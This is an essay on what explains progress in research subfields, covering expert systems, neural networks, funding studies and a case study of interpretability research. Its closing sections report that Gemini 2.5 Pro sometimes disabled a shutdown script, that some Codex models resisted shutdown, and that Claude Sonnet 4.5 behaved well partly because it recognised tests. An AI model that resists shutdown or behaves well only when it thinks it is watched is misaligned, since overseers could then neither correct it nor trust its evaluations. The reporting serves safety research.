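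Funding returned with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. In a 1979 evaluation of Stanford's MYCIN, outside experts rated 65% of its meningitis treatments acceptable, while the ratings for five Stanford faculty members ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used another system, XCON, to work out which parts each order needed, and estimates of its savings ranged from $25 million to $40 million a year.

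Governments followed. Japan spent more than 50 billion yen on its Fifth Generation project between 1982 and 1992. DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme over a similar period, and Britain's Alvey programme had £350 million, including £150 million from industry. These programmes also paid for chips and parallel computers, so expert systems received only part of this money, but neural network researchers had nothing comparable.

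The systems were hard to extend. Engineers had to extract rules from specialists in long interviews, and a program could fail badly on a case just outside its rules. XCON grew to around 10,000 rules, and its maintainers had to check how each change affected the others, which is the kind of dependence between parts that McNerney and colleagues modelled. The market for computers built for this work collapsed in 1987. Rule-based programs remained useful in narrow jobs such as checking tax returns, but money was clearly not enough to turn them into the general reasoning systems that the big programmes had promised.

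Neural networks had meanwhile made a comeback. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used the method to read handwritten cheques. By about 2000, however, most machine-learning researchers preferred methods that were easier to train and better understood.

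In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research agreed to fund a programme on neural networks led by Hinton. The money, reportedly less than $400,000 at first, helped a small group, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, to meet regularly and keep working on an unpopular idea. That may be a good use of small sums, because a scattered group of specialists is hard to reassemble. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* summarises Fabian Waldinger's study of German science departments that lost staff to Nazi dismissals or buildings to Allied bombs. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, about four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings, and departments took far longer to recover from losing scientists. Those dismissed included some of the best scientists in the world, so losing average ones would presumably matter less.

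The Canadian programme deserves only part of the credit. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland also worked on neural networks throughout these years. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues there trained ordinary networks by backpropagation on a graphics processor, a chip designed for video games, and reached a record low error rate of 0.35% on a standard test of handwritten digits. The training method was more than twenty years old, and the main change was faster hardware.

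Researchers had also lacked data. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had built ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs labelled by tens of thousands of online workers, and ran a yearly contest on part of it. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million of the photographs, using two graphics cards for five or six days. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They based much of its design on LeCun's networks from 1989.

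Most of the money that neural network research needed had gone into graphics chips, and people who wanted better video games had paid for those. The researchers' own budgets could therefore stay small. The large sums came after the breakthrough, beginning with the $44 million that Google paid for Hinton's three-person company a few months later. Budgets and results in neural network research would show a strong correlation over the whole period, but much of it would exist because results attracted funding.

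### What more money does at the margin

The best evidence on small funding increases comes from accidents in how agencies distribute money. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat used one at the NIH. About 180 committees there, each covering a scientific topic, score applications, and 27 institutes and centres, most of them devoted to particular diseases, fund them. The institutes fund applications by their rank within a committee, so an application can win money in one committee and miss out in another with the same score, depending on who else applied. As a result, some combinations of topic and disease receive extra money for reasons that have little to do with their promise.

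In Myers's summary, an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by companies, and half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. More money therefore seems to cause more useful research, but a funder who wants progress on one disease gets only part of the benefit. In an earlier version of *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2023) describes a similar result from a study of US energy department grants to small firms, which some states topped up by 25% to 100%. An extra $1 million led to about 2.9 more patents worldwide, but the firms that received the money produced only 0.75 of them.

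Patents are a proxy, and many are worthless. The estimates are also averages over many areas and researchers. *Productivity Beliefs and* (2025) notes that economists still know little about how the return on extra money varies across researchers. They can't yet say whether a subfield with poor feedback would benefit as much from a large increase in funding as the average one.

### Getting scientists to move

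A funder can also try to enlarge a neglected subfield by paying people to enter it. *The Elasticity of Science*, by Myers, estimated the cost of doing this using 453 NIH calls for research on specified topics, issued between 2006 and 2009. Myers measured how closely the text of each call matched each scientist's earlier papers, then modelled who applied. The model had to allow for competition because a scientist may avoid a generous call that will attract many rivals. Ignoring this would make scientists look less interested in money than they are.

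Getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took about four times the expected funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small change. In one of Myers's examples, a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might, without an incentive, move on to testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys. It would take the fourfold increase to make them equally willing to work on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

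A call's closeness to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than the size of the award. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists have good reasons to stay with their topics, since a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000 and skills don't transfer easily. NIH staff also used these calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, so scientists may already have found the topics unattractive, which would make changing topics look harder than it usually is.

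Scientists who won the targeted grants made lasting changes to their research direction, and they published at least as much as scientists funded through open competitions. But these estimates concern people with established careers. A student choosing a first topic has no equipment to abandon and few habits to unlearn, so paying for new positions may be a much cheaper way to build a subfield than attracting professors from other subfields.

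### When a leading scientist dies

Newcomers may stay away even when money is available. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Software that compares papers' wording and keywords identified 3,076 narrow subfields around the scientists' recent work, averaging about 76 earlier papers each. For comparison, the economists chose 31,142 similar subfields around scientists who had not died.

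After the death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and within five years this made up for the collaborators' decline. The increase was largest among highly cited papers. The number in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise. Most of the additional authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but cited newer research from outside it.

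Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs that the stars had been blocking rivals. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH committee that judged applications, and another three had edited journals, so direct control can't explain much. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. More of them entered when the star had been especially accomplished, and fewer when the star's close collaborators still held influential positions, though this last pattern was statistically weaker.

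The number of NIH grants linked to outsiders' papers rose by about 12%, and the number linked to collaborators' papers fell by about 23%, although nobody had decided to put more money into these subfields. Money had moved along with the people and ideas. Anyone who looked only at budgets would have concluded that new grants had revived them.

Azoulay and colleagues found that the outsiders' total output stayed the same, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. They did not find that science as a whole sped up. The study covers only the life sciences, where a newcomer can often start with an ordinary laboratory. In particle physics, whoever controls the collider may have much more say over who enters the field next.

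### Very large fields

More researchers do not always bring more progress. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that larger fields renewed themselves more slowly. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of its citations and the least-cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, those shares were 16.7% and just over 20%. The ranking of the top papers also changed less as fields grew. Across all subjects, the correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's rose from 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 at 100,000.

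They also used a measure of whether a paper displaces earlier work. Let n₁ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, n₂ the number that cite both, and n₃ the number that cite only its references. Then

D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃).

A paper has a positive D if most of the papers that cite it do not also cite the work it built on. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers had a positive D, compared with 27% in fields with 10,000 and 13% in fields with 100,000.

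Chu and Evans think that readers with too many papers to follow fall back on well-known ones, and that authors then present their own work as an extension of these. They also think new ideas arrive so quickly that they crowd one another out before any can spread. If this is right, funding more papers could slow a field down.

Age might also explain the pattern. Fields usually grow as they age, and an old field may have settled on its basic ideas because they are correct. Chu and Evans tested this by adding the calendar year to their model. A tenfold increase in papers still raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing did, but they admit that they can't rule out age as a cause. Another possible explanation is that researchers now have to learn much more before they can add anything new, which *Pandora's Box* (2023) mentions in connection with a similar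 decline in disruptive papers.

Citations may also reflect things other than new ideas. Physics Today's *It's all too much* suggests that the most-cited papers may not be the revolutionary ones. Many of them describe laboratory methods or statistical tools, which a field can keep citing while its theories change completely. D also depends on the length of a paper's reference list. Suppose each later paper that cites a new one has a 2% chance of also citing any given reference in it. If the new paper has 10 references, about 82% of these later papers will cite none of them, and D will be positive. If it has 50, only about 36% will cite none of them, and D will be negative, even though the idea is just as new. Reference lists have grown longer over the same decades in which the fields have grown.

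The subjects Chu and Evans studied are also thousands of times larger than Azoulay and colleagues' subfields. A subject can appear stalled overall while small groups within it progress quickly. Artificial intelligence was already one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data when neural networks transformed it within a few years of 2012. There is good evidence that attention becomes concentrated in very large fields, but much weaker evidence that growth itself slows discovery.

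### Better trials or more papers

The effect of extra money on a subfield with poor feedback depends on what the money buys. In the earlier model of noisy trials, doubling the budget would halve the time researchers need. Raising the accuracy of each trial from 55% to 70% would cut the number of trials needed about sixteenfold, so the more accurate trials would be worth buying even at ten times the price.

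Producing more results helps researchers very little if they can't tell the good ones from the bad. Twice as many small candidate-gene studies, for example, would mostly have produced twice as many false positives, whereas the money geneticists spent on large samples gave them reliable answers.

Individual laboratories have little reason to pay for shared datasets, since rivals benefit from them as much as the builders do. Grant reviewers may not favor them either. Fei-Fei Li reportedly failed to win US government grants for ImageNet. DARPA's speech evaluations are a better precedent, because the agency paid for the common tests.

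A good dataset doesn't guarantee that researchers will use all of it. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* shows that scientists still neglect highly promising human genes that existing technology could study, even though the human genome is unusually well mapped. Possible reasons include a shortage of chemical reagents for these genes, the grants available, and the career risks for young researchers. Funders may have to pay for follow-up work as well as mapping.

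Building a test also requires knowing what a right answer would look like. Li could pay strangers to label photographs because nearly everyone agrees on whether a picture shows a leopard. Where specialists disagree about what counts as a solution, funding can keep them working, as it did in Canada, but they have to settle the disagreement before anyone can build the test.

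## How well these features predict progress

Feedback, tractability, shared tests and funding all help to explain why some subfields advanced faster than their neighbours, but the people who offered these explanations usually already knew which subfields had advanced. These features can help someone choose a subfield today only if they also predict progress, and hardly anyone has tested this directly. The closest studies compare whole disciplines, forecast how fast technologies improve, or simulate groups of scientists.

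### The hierarchy of the sciences

Auguste Comte ranked the sciences from astronomy down to sociology by how simple and general their subjects were. According to modern versions of his hierarchy, researchers who study simpler things find it easier to agree and to accumulate knowledge.

Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, looked for the hierarchy in 2,434 papers from 20 disciplines that reported testing a hypothesis. The results at least partly supported the hypothesis in 84% of the papers. This share was lowest in space science (70.2%) and highest in psychology and psychiatry (91.5%). After adjustment for papers with several hypotheses, the odds of a positive result were about five times as high in psychology or economics as in space science. They were 2.3 times as high in the social sciences as in the physical sciences.

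Physicists usually have less noisy data than psychologists, so if both groups' hypotheses were equally likely to be true, physicists should report more positive results. Fanelli therefore suspects that researchers in the "softer" sciences have more freedom to find what they expect and to leave failures unpublished. They may also test hypotheses they already have good reason to believe, which would be harmless.

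The effect is real but weak. Knowing a paper's discipline reduced the error in predicting its result by at most 5.1%, and applied disciplines showed no clear trend. The hierarchy is even less help in choosing between neighbours. The odds of a positive result were 2.4 times as high in physics as in space science, which is about the same as the gap between the social and physical sciences. (The estimate for physics is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 5.1.)

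Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, measured agreement among researchers more directly, using nearly 29,000 papers published in 12 disciplines at the start of 2012. They reasoned that researchers who agree on the basics can write shorter papers, cite fewer and newer works, and share many references with the few colleagues who work on the same problem. On most of these measures the biological sciences fell between the physical and the social sciences, as the hierarchy predicts.

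However, a field can agree without making progress. Physicists wrongly agreed for years that von Neumann had ruled out hidden properties. Agreement may also result from past progress and be a poor guide to what comes next. The US National Research Council's *Progress in Science* (2007) cites the sociologist Stephen Cole, who found that half the works cited in physics and chemistry textbooks from the 1970s dated from before 1900, while half of those in sociology textbooks dated from after 1960. But when reviewers rated proposals for new research, their ratings varied twice as much in meteorology as in economics. Natural scientists agree more than social scientists about established results, but not noticeably more about what to try next.

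### Forecasts from patents

Forecasters have better data on technologies, because engineers have measured the performance of some of them for decades. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee looked for features of patents that predict how much a technology improves each year in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (2020). The best predictor was centrality, roughly how many chains of citations run through the patents that a technology builds on. Across 30 technologies, centrality accounted for 64% of the variance in improvement rates, so the typical error was about 60% (the square root of 0.36) of the error from guessing the average rate every time.

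*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) then applied the method to 1,757 technologies, which together cover nearly all US patents. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the predicted rates ranged from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for a kind of information-exchange system, and more than 80% of the technologies had rates below 25%. At 2% a year, performance takes about 35 years to double, and at 25% it takes about three.

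The number of patents in a technology, a rough measure of the effort put into it, was not a strong indicator of faster improvement, MIT News reports. Effort alone therefore doesn't seem to set the pace, although more of it might still speed up a given technology. Rates may also differ because of how much a technology's parts depend on one another, according to McNerney and colleagues' model of design complexity.

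Most of these predictions remain untested. The 30 measured technologies account for less than 15% of US patents, and Singh told MIT News that people have rarely, if ever, measured long-run performance in software or clinical medicine. Yet most of the technologies with the highest predicted rates are software. The method also needs patents, so it is of little use for emerging technologies, which are the ones a funder would most like to know about. *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* uses the same method to compare branches of applied AI, but the method can't rate research that seldom leads to patents, such as most mathematics.

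Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, thought that an earlier method of this kind would be useful for more than ten years ahead. That is a long time for any forecast. In a model from Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), the logarithm of a technology's cost changes every year by a fixed amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. If a forecaster estimates the fixed amount from m years of data and the shocks are independent, a forecast for T years ahead has an error variance of

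K²(T + T²/m).

Forecasts for these technologies go wrong because shocks accumulate and because the trend is misjudged. With five years of data, the variance of the forecast error is 25 times as large at ten years as at one, so the typical error is five times as large. These technologies at least have a trend to extend, unlike a subfield that has never solved its main problem.

### A simulation of rival schools

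Disciplines that split into rival schools tend to progress slowly. The splits may slow progress, slow progress may cause splits, or something else may cause both. To find out which is most plausible, Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015), in *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*, simulated 100 scientists as points on a plane, with the right answer to their research question in the middle. At each step a scientist's position x changes by

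(h − x)/τ + v + noise,

where h is the right answer, v is the direction and speed in which the scientist is exploring, and a large τ means that the evidence is weak. Scientists also adjust v towards the average of everyone within a distance R of them.

The scientists start in a square with sides of length 1. When R was at least 0.15, they almost always eventually agreed on an answer close to the right one. When R was 0.03, they formed separate schools and stayed further from the right one. Starting with more schools slowed progress, but starting closer to the truth didn't reduce the number of schools. Between 58% and 92% of each parameter's effect on progress came through the number of schools.

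The reason is mostly averaging. A scientist working alone stops where the evidence cancels their exploring, at a distance from the truth of τ times their speed. If 25 scientists explore at the same speed in random directions and then adopt the average, the group moves at about a fifth of that speed, so it stops about five times closer to the truth. Small schools lose most of this benefit, and averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

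Large groups can also agree on a wrong answer. In one run with weak evidence (τ = 10) and a large radius, the scientists reached a consensus far from the truth. Stronger evidence brought them closer and reduced the number of schools, which supports the emphasis on feedback.

Balietti and colleagues describe their approach as purely theoretical and didn't compare their model with any real discipline. The model assumes that there is a single right answer and that evidence pulls researchers toward it more strongly the further away they are. The second assumption seems too optimistic, because badly mistaken researchers often get no clear signal.

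### Why explanations look better than forecasts

Suppose that ten out of 100 subfields succeed, and that nine of those ten and 45 of the other 90 have fast feedback. A historian who studies only the successes will find fast feedback in 90% of them. But only nine of the 54 subfields with fast feedback (17%) succeed, compared with one of the 46 without it (2%). Fast feedback is therefore useful for predicting success, but a funder who backed every subfield that had it would back five failures for every success.

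Comparing neighbouring subfields doesn't remove this problem. People compare colliders with cold atoms, or candidate genes with genome-wide studies, because they already know the results diverged. Few would think to write about two neighbours that had very different feedback but advanced equally fast, though such pairs would be the best evidence against the theory.

Success also improves the features that are supposed to explain it. Cold-atom physicists made their experiments much faster after they produced the first condensates, and Google paid for neural networks after the 2012 contest. Anyone who judges a subfield after its breakthrough will find better feedback and more money than it had before.

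One remedy is hindcasting, which *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) describes as pretending to be in the past. The forecaster makes a forecast using only data from before a certain date, then checks it against what happened. Even so, a hindcast can still rely on information from the future. That study predicts costs partly from the total number of units produced, and assumes the forecaster knows future production. This is a reasonable way to test the method, but a real forecaster would have to guess future production.

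New tools from outside can also change a subfield's prospects quickly. Until about 2013, most biologists who froze proteins and photographed them with an electron microscope could see only rough outlines, and colleagues mocked the work as "blobology". Within a few years, better cameras and software let them locate individual atoms in many proteins. Someone who looked only at the subfield's past results would not have predicted this, though the people building the cameras might have. AI agents could have a similar effect in subfields where researchers spend most of their time programming. Spescha notes that agents have already shifted programmers' work from writing code to checking it.

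### Spescha's forecasts and the National Research Council

Spescha expects progress in every science to slow eventually, once the things it studies become too large, small, complex, expensive or hard to replicate. Computer science is an exception so far. Spescha thinks a lack of money limits it more than its subject matter does, so more funding would speed it up, which is probably not true of many other sciences. Spescha also expects large steps in technology to come as a surprise, because they usually create something new instead of improving a familiar product.

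The first forecast has no date, so continued progress can't refute it. Better instruments can also let scientists study remote objects that they couldn't study before. Astronomers confirmed the first planet around another Sun-like star in 1995 and now know of thousands. The forecast about computer science is easier to test, because economists could look for accidental increases in its funding, as they did with medical grants. If Spescha is right about surprises, though, nobody can forecast the largest advances from a subfield's present state.

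When the National Research Council advised the US National Institute on Aging on choosing between lines of research, it also found no theory that could reliably predict which would lead to advances. It thought the most important discoveries were the least predictable.

It also warned against relying on signs of vitality, such as a growing number of papers or an influx of promising students. Funders can create this activity themselves and then mistake it for progress. Cold fusion was briefly a lively subject because most scientists thought it wouldn't work. By contrast, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that many social scientists had become disillusioned with game theory, but it later spread through the social and natural sciences, and in 1994 John Nash received a Nobel prize for his work on it.

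The Council wrote that an unproductive field may be "stagnant, fallow, or pregnant", so the same poor record could be a reason to cut its funding, increase it or redirect the work. It advised funders to consult people who know a field well but have no stake in it, and to spread their money over several kinds of research. It based this advice on histories of science and its members' experience on review panels, not on a trial of forecasting methods. That evidence supports the claim that nobody had a reliable method in 2007, but not that one is impossible. Fanelli's studies, the patent forecasts and the simulation all came later, and none of them predicts the progress of a research subfield.

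### A checklist of five items

The evidence is too weak for a formula, but a checklist can record what a subfield has and lacks at a given date. Each item scores 0 for low, 1 for intermediate or 2 for high.

| Item | Question to ask | High mark (2) | Low mark (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | How soon and how reliably do researchers find out that an idea is wrong? | Within weeks, from trials that other groups can repeat | After many years, or from trials that often come out positive by chance |
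| Validity of the proxy | How much more likely is a method to serve the goal if it does well on the measure? | Researchers have checked the measure against the goal and know why they go together | Nobody has checked, or useless methods also do well |
| Tractability | Can researchers move the problem with the tools they have? | They know the cause, can change one part at a time and have partial solutions that others extended | They can't name a next step that they could carry out |
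| Shared tests | Do competing groups compare their methods on the same task? | Regularly, on fresh data and with an agreed score | Each group chooses its own examples |
| Funding | Can researchers afford the trials that would teach them most? | Yes, and experienced people can stay for years | No, or the experienced people are leaving |

The scorer should first write down the date and the goal, then use only what people knew at that date. Four of the items mainly concern how fast a subfield moves, while validity of the proxy concerns its direction. A subfield with a high total but a low score for validity may therefore be moving quickly towards the wrong thing.

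The forecast depends heavily on how many of the items a subfield needs. Suppose a subfield has a 70% chance of being good enough on each item, independently of the others. The chance that it has what it needs is 17% if it needs all five items and 84% if any three are enough. Spescha's view is closer to requiring all of them, at least for the six properties of test results. But not every item here can be necessary, because mathematicians make steady progress without any common task or score.

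Efforts to cure chronic hepatitis B and C are a useful pair of cases for testing these features, because their prospects changed at a known time.

| Item | Hepatitis B, 1998 | Hepatitis C, 1998 | Hepatitis C, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Validity of the proxy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tractability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared tests | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Funding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 7 |
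| Lowest mark | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In 1998, virologists could quickly test hepatitis B drugs in cells, but a fall in the amount of virus was weak evidence of a cure, because the virus usually came back after treatment. Hepatitis C researchers had no good way to test drugs in cells, but they had a good proxy for a cure, since patients who still had no detectable virus six months after treatment rarely relapsed. About 40% of patients reached that point with the best treatment of the time, a long and unpleasant course of interferon and ribavirin.

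Under a rule that lets strong items offset weak ones, hepatitis B was slightly ahead in 1998, although changing one mark would make it a tie. Under a rule that treats every item as necessary, neither subfield was likely to find a cure. The replicon then gave hepatitis C researchers fast feedback and a common system for comparing compounds. By 2000 both rules favoured hepatitis C, more than a decade before its new drugs could cure most patients.

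The example illustrates the two rules but doesn't test them, because anyone who fills in these marks today already knows the outcome. It does suggest that a low mark can be a poor reason to give up on a field, even when the field can't progress until the mark improves. Hepatitis C researchers needed better feedback, and somebody supplied it within a year. A forecaster should therefore also ask whether anyone has a plausible way to raise the lowest mark.

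The marks also depend on the goal. Hepatitis B would have deserved a much higher mark for its proxy if the goal had been to prevent liver damage rather than cure the infection, because suppressing the virus protects the liver even when the virus never goes away.

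## Interpretability: rapid growth and a dispute over what to measure

Interpretability researchers can experiment on a neural network far more freely than biologists can on a brain. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of a small language model, notes that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input. A neuron here is a unit that combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. Most of these experiments take minutes or days. Researchers have found it much harder to agree on what to measure.

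### Why networks are hard to read

The ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a trained network, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made this comparison in 2021, and hoped that reverse-engineering networks would explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. According to Anthropic (2025), researchers pursue this goal by first looking for features, the understandable building blocks of the network's computations, and then tracing the circuits through which these features interact.

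Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's building blocks, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns, each spread across several neurons.

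Suppose a network represents three concepts, A, B and C, with two neurons. Each concept is an arrow of length 1 in a plane whose coordinates are the two neurons' activations, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, the next layer measures how far the activations extend along that concept's arrow and treats negative values as zero. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, which counts as zero. If A and B are both present, their arrows add, and the readings are 0.5 for each and zero for C, the right pair at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and all three readings are zero. The scheme works as long as few concepts occur together, but neither neuron stands for a single concept.

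### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate such overlapping patterns. They run the original model on a large amount of text and record the activity of one layer at every token, which is a word or part of a word. Each recording is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list, f, whose entries researchers call latents, and then tries to rebuild the original from f:

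f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here σ sets small values to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents in f that are not zero).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Google DeepMind trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on activations of only 3,584 numbers from a layer of its Gemma 2 model.

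For each token, the result is a short list of active latents, each of which adds its own fixed pattern to the reconstruction. Researchers guess what a latent stands for by reading the texts in which it is most active. To do this for thousands of latents, they have a language model write the descriptions and then use them to predict the latents' activity in other texts. They rate a latent as more interpretable when the predictions are closer to its actual activity.

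The training formula does not require a latent to mean anything. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that this sparsity penalty depends only on how many latents are active on average. Suppose 1,000 latents have an average of ten active per token. Each could be active on 1% of tokens, or five could be active on every token and the other 995 on about 0.5% each. The penalty is the same in both cases, but a latent that is always active is unlikely to represent anything specific. The team largely eliminated such latents by adding a penalty on the square of each latent's activation frequency, which made reconstruction slightly worse.

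Averaging the interpretability scores leaves a similar loophole. An autoencoder could have a huge number of latents that each detect one pair of words, plus a few thousand that copy the input. Its average score would be very high, even though the copying latents did all the reconstruction.

### Better scores, weak results

After 2023, researchers designed autoencoders that reconstructed model activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* points out that most studies stopped at such measures, and few examined whether autoencoders were more useful than standard methods. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody could say how useful it was to reduce the error without eliminating it.

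In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported a test on a practical task, recognising when a user asks a model for something harmful. The standard method is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activity with weights learned from labelled examples. The team trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

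The team expected autoencoders to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training data. The score was the probability that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not separate the training prompts well. Classifiers with about 20 latents could, but did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

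To find out why, the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity. The score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed the loss.

This was only one task, and Smith and colleagues are no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have done best on it, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) also found no consistent benefit across many datasets, and other groups had disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Google DeepMind made the method a lower priority and suspected that the subfield had invested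 too much in it.

Autoencoders were still good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so the team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws with simpler methods. In another project, researchers found latents that indicated whether a model had facts about a person or thing. Changing these latents could make the model invent an answer when it lacked the facts, or respond "I don't know" to an easy question.

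In early 2024, autoencoder researchers had fast, repeatable feedback and broadly comparable scores, but they had not checked whether those scores tracked usefulness. The checklist would have been a useful warning. Anyone could have noticed the missing check at the time, although its importance is easier to see now.

Explanations can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit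 alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had largely given up on complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and measure progress towards it with a valid proxy task on today's models.

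The team makes this proposal because its priority is that artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most tasks, turns out well, and because it wants its research to pay off within about ten years. It also believes that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that researchers can check, so it would want quick feedback even if such AI were 20 years away. People who mainly want to understand networks for their own sake have less reason to agree, though the team thinks they should still test their insights on objective tasks.

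The team also thought circumstances had changed, because models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in how developers score them. Most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the remaining error showed no sign of disappearing.

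The team argues that researchers should try the simplest methods first, even if these don't involve looking inside the network. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving maths problems that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they specified that shutdown did, it always complied. This explanation may not hold for every model, because Palisade Research found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after this clarification.

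Google DeepMind accepts that methods can do well on its proxy tasks and still fail at the problem those tasks stand for. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic gave the model 100 made-up scenarios in which it had a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The model misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of its responses mentioned that the scenario might be a test. It may therefore be well behaved in general, or only when it recognises a test.

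Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers tried to tell these apart. They collected 14 patterns of internal activity that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, and the other four were steering vectors made from pairs of sentences, such as one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI talking to a user. They then suppressed each pattern in turn while the model responded to the scenarios.

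Suppressing any of the 14 patterns made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 5% or fewer of the scenarios and at most in 8–9%. Suppressing ten random patterns of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour wasn't simply a result of disturbing the network. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any intervention.

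Google DeepMind presents this as interpretability researchers repairing a broken safety test, which is partly right. But the 8% figure is the highest of 14 results and probably exaggerates the effect. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, or one to a few cases, while in scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. The patterns may also have contained something related to ethical behaviour, or suppressing them may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one case the model deleted incriminating files without writing anything about the decision, which was unusual for it. Anthropic concludes only that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests.

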